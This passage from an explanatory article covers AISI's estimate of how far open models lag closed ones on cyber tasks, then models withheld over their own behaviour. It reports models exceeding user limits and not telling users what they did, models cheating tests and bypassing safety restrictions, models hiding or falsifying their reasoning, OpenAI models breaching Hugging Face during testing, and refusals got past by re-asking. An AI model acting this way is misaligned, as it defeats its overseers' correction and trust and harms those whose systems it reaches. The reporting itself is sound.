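| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier, on the main range |

AISI estimated an overall lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models from January to September 2025. It had fewer ranges than short tasks and considered the range results weaker evidence. The main range requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, but it has no active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

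Both models are too large to run on a phone or an ordinary laptop, so the estimate doesn't show that someone could soon run Mythos Preview's equal at home. But a criminal group or government could rent suitable machines, and the models are cheap to use. AISI put the cost of one long attempt on a cyber range at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

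AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would have arrived between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The lag could be longer because the newest abilities are harder to reproduce. Keeping Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations presumably also made it harder for others to train models on its output.

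A few months is less than the nine months OpenAI withheld GPT-2, but it may be more useful. Defenders can repair a lot of software in that time if they have the better model and people install the repairs. The main objection to withholding GPT-2 was that others could replicate it. That objection doesn't rule out restricting Mythos Preview, but it means Anthropic and its partners have to work quickly.

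### Models withheld because of their own behaviour

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 for a different reason. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users had set and for telling them what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between training a model to respect its limits and training it not to give up as soon as a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

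GPT-2 is a poor precedent for withholding systems such as GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and the model only produced text when prompted. Newer systems can use software and carry out long tasks, so an error in their training can cause harm without a malicious user. Keeping such a model from the public protects customers, but it doesn't prevent harm the model might do while the company trains or tests it. In July 2026, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them.

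In November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could safely release their most capable models. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) says that Axios relied on more than 24 people familiar with the internal debates, who described two technical problems. Models rewarded in training for passing tests were getting better at cheating, even if this meant bypassing safety restrictions. Some models also showed less of their reasoning or produced false accounts of it, which made them harder to supervise.

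Some sources thought the problems were solvable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One option in between was to keep future models for internal use. Another, mentioned in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, was to limit access to business and scientific uses.

The report should be read with some caution because most of its sources were anonymous and outsiders can't examine the models. But the companies' public replies were consistent with much of it. OpenAI said new safety requirements might slow its releases, and it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that its responsibility begins during training. Neither company has announced that it will stop releasing models.

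Anthropic's reply identifies the main weakness of internal use as a safety measure. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 from the public, but had little use for the model internally. A company that withheld a far more capable system would keep using it for its own research, and could gain a large advantage over everyone else. Outside researchers also couldn't check whether the company had good reasons for withholding the model, or whether its employees could control it.
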